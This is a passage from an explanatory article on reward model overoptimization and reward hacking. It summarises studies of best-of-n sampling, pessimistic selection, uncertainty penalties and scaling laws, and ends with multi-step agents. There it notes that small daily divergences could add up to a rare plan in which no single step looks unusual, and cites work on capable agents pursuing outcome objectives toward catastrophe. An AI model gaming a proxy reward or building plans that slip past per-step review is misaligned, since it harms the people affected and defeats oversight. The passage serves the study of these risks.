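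For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A model can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have large effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

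### Choosing n, hedging and pessimism

Later work asks how to stop near the peak, or how to avoid the decline altogether. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how much worse best-of-n sampling can be than a good comparison model. When rewards run from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

C/n + ε√n

ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, and C measures how much more often the comparison model gives its answers than the reference model does. As n grows, the first term falls because a good answer is more likely to appear, while the second rises because rare answers with mistaken scores are more likely to appear. With C at 10 and ε at 0.01, the bound is 0.20 for n = 100 and 0.33 for n = 1,000.

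Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, aims to choose each answer y with probability

P(y) × max(0, r(y) − λ)/β

where r(y) is the proxy score, β sets how closely the agent follows the reference model, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This resembles a satisficer with a threshold of λ that favours answers according to how far they exceed it. An answer's probability can rise by a factor of at most about R/β, where R is the highest possible score. Maximizing the score with a KL penalty of the same strength can raise it by a factor of about exp(R/β). If R/β is 10, the two limits are about 10 and 22,000.

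Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, harder mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They generated the answers with Phi-3-Mini, using n = 8,192 for best-of-n. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, selecting with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% under best-of-n and raised it by 0.9% under pessimism. With a larger reward model, both methods raised accuracy by about 12%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for it but didn't adjust n for best-of-n.

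Adjusting n may be enough for some purposes. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) evaluate methods by how often a judge would prefer their answers to the reference model's, instead of by average reward. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this standard, although a larger n can still make answers worse. Their remedy penalizes only the probability an agent assigns beyond M times the reference probability. In the factory, with M = 2, the agent that seizes one day in ten has an excess of 0.1 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.098, while the quantilizer with q = 0.5 has none. The penalty can therefore distinguish these two agents even though they have the same KL divergence.

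A designer who can check some answers for true quality can search for the n at which average true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, as n increases, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so the search can't stop at a minor peak by mistake. The paper also studies a softer rule that draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the proxy score and a lower λ gives it less weight. At the best λ, small differences in proxy score no longer predict true quality among the answers chosen.

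In one test, a small model generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and the researchers made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. The softer rule with the best λ gave 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

*From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the scores of uncertain answers. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary GSM8K answers, and its prediction error on a new answer is the penalty. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B's answers at the best n and at n = 512.

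| Selection by | GSM8K, best n and n = 512 | MATH-500, best n and n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n and n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% and 71.5% | 11.5% and 8.5% | 17.3% and 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% and 81.1% | 12.3% and 10.1% | 18.5% and 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty alone | 81.3% and 80.3% | 13.6% and 11.9% | 22.9% and 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets of problems. But on the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. Using the reward model made the results on those sets worse, and the penalty only partly corrected this.

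More preference data also makes it safe to optimize harder, though the benefit grows slowly. In a model where true rewards are normally distributed, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log m, K)

where m is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Any divergence beyond about log m is wasted or harmful. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles the useful divergence, and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

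They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, selecting among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The square root of log m explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, log m without the square root fit about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

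### Agents that plan over many steps

In all these experiments, the episode ends when the model answers a prompt, so the answer doesn't affect what the model can do next. The worst result is a wrong or low-scoring answer. A factory agent's choices affect its later options, and its mistakes can harm other people.

Small divergences add up, as they do when quantilizing one step at a time. If the factory agent has a divergence of only 0.1 bits a day, the total over a year is 36.5 bits. That is enough for the agent to be certain to carry out a sequence of actions that the manager would complete about once in 100 billion attempts. The manager would take each step of that sequence 93% of the time, so no single day would look unusual. Single-answer experiments can't show whether an agent would find such a sequence or how the sequence would affect the neighbours.

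Best-of-n sampling also searches only among answers that the original model produces. Even with n = 60,000, it will almost never find an answer that the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing. A planner can build an equally unlikely plan one step at a time, if each step brings it closer to a high score. The models that generated the answers in these studies had at most 7 billion parameters. The gold reward models may also make some of the same errors as the proxies trained to imitate them.

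The theory doesn't fully cover such agents either. Kwa and colleagues extend their KL result to sequences of actions by assuming that each action's result is deterministic and that the reward depends only on the final state. Both assumptions hold for writing a text, but neither holds for running a factory where batches can fail.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines capable agents in complex environments more directly. Marklund et al. observe that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, but they give conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. This mathematical result agrees with the rise and fall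 in the best-of-n experiments, but the right amount for a real agent is unknown.
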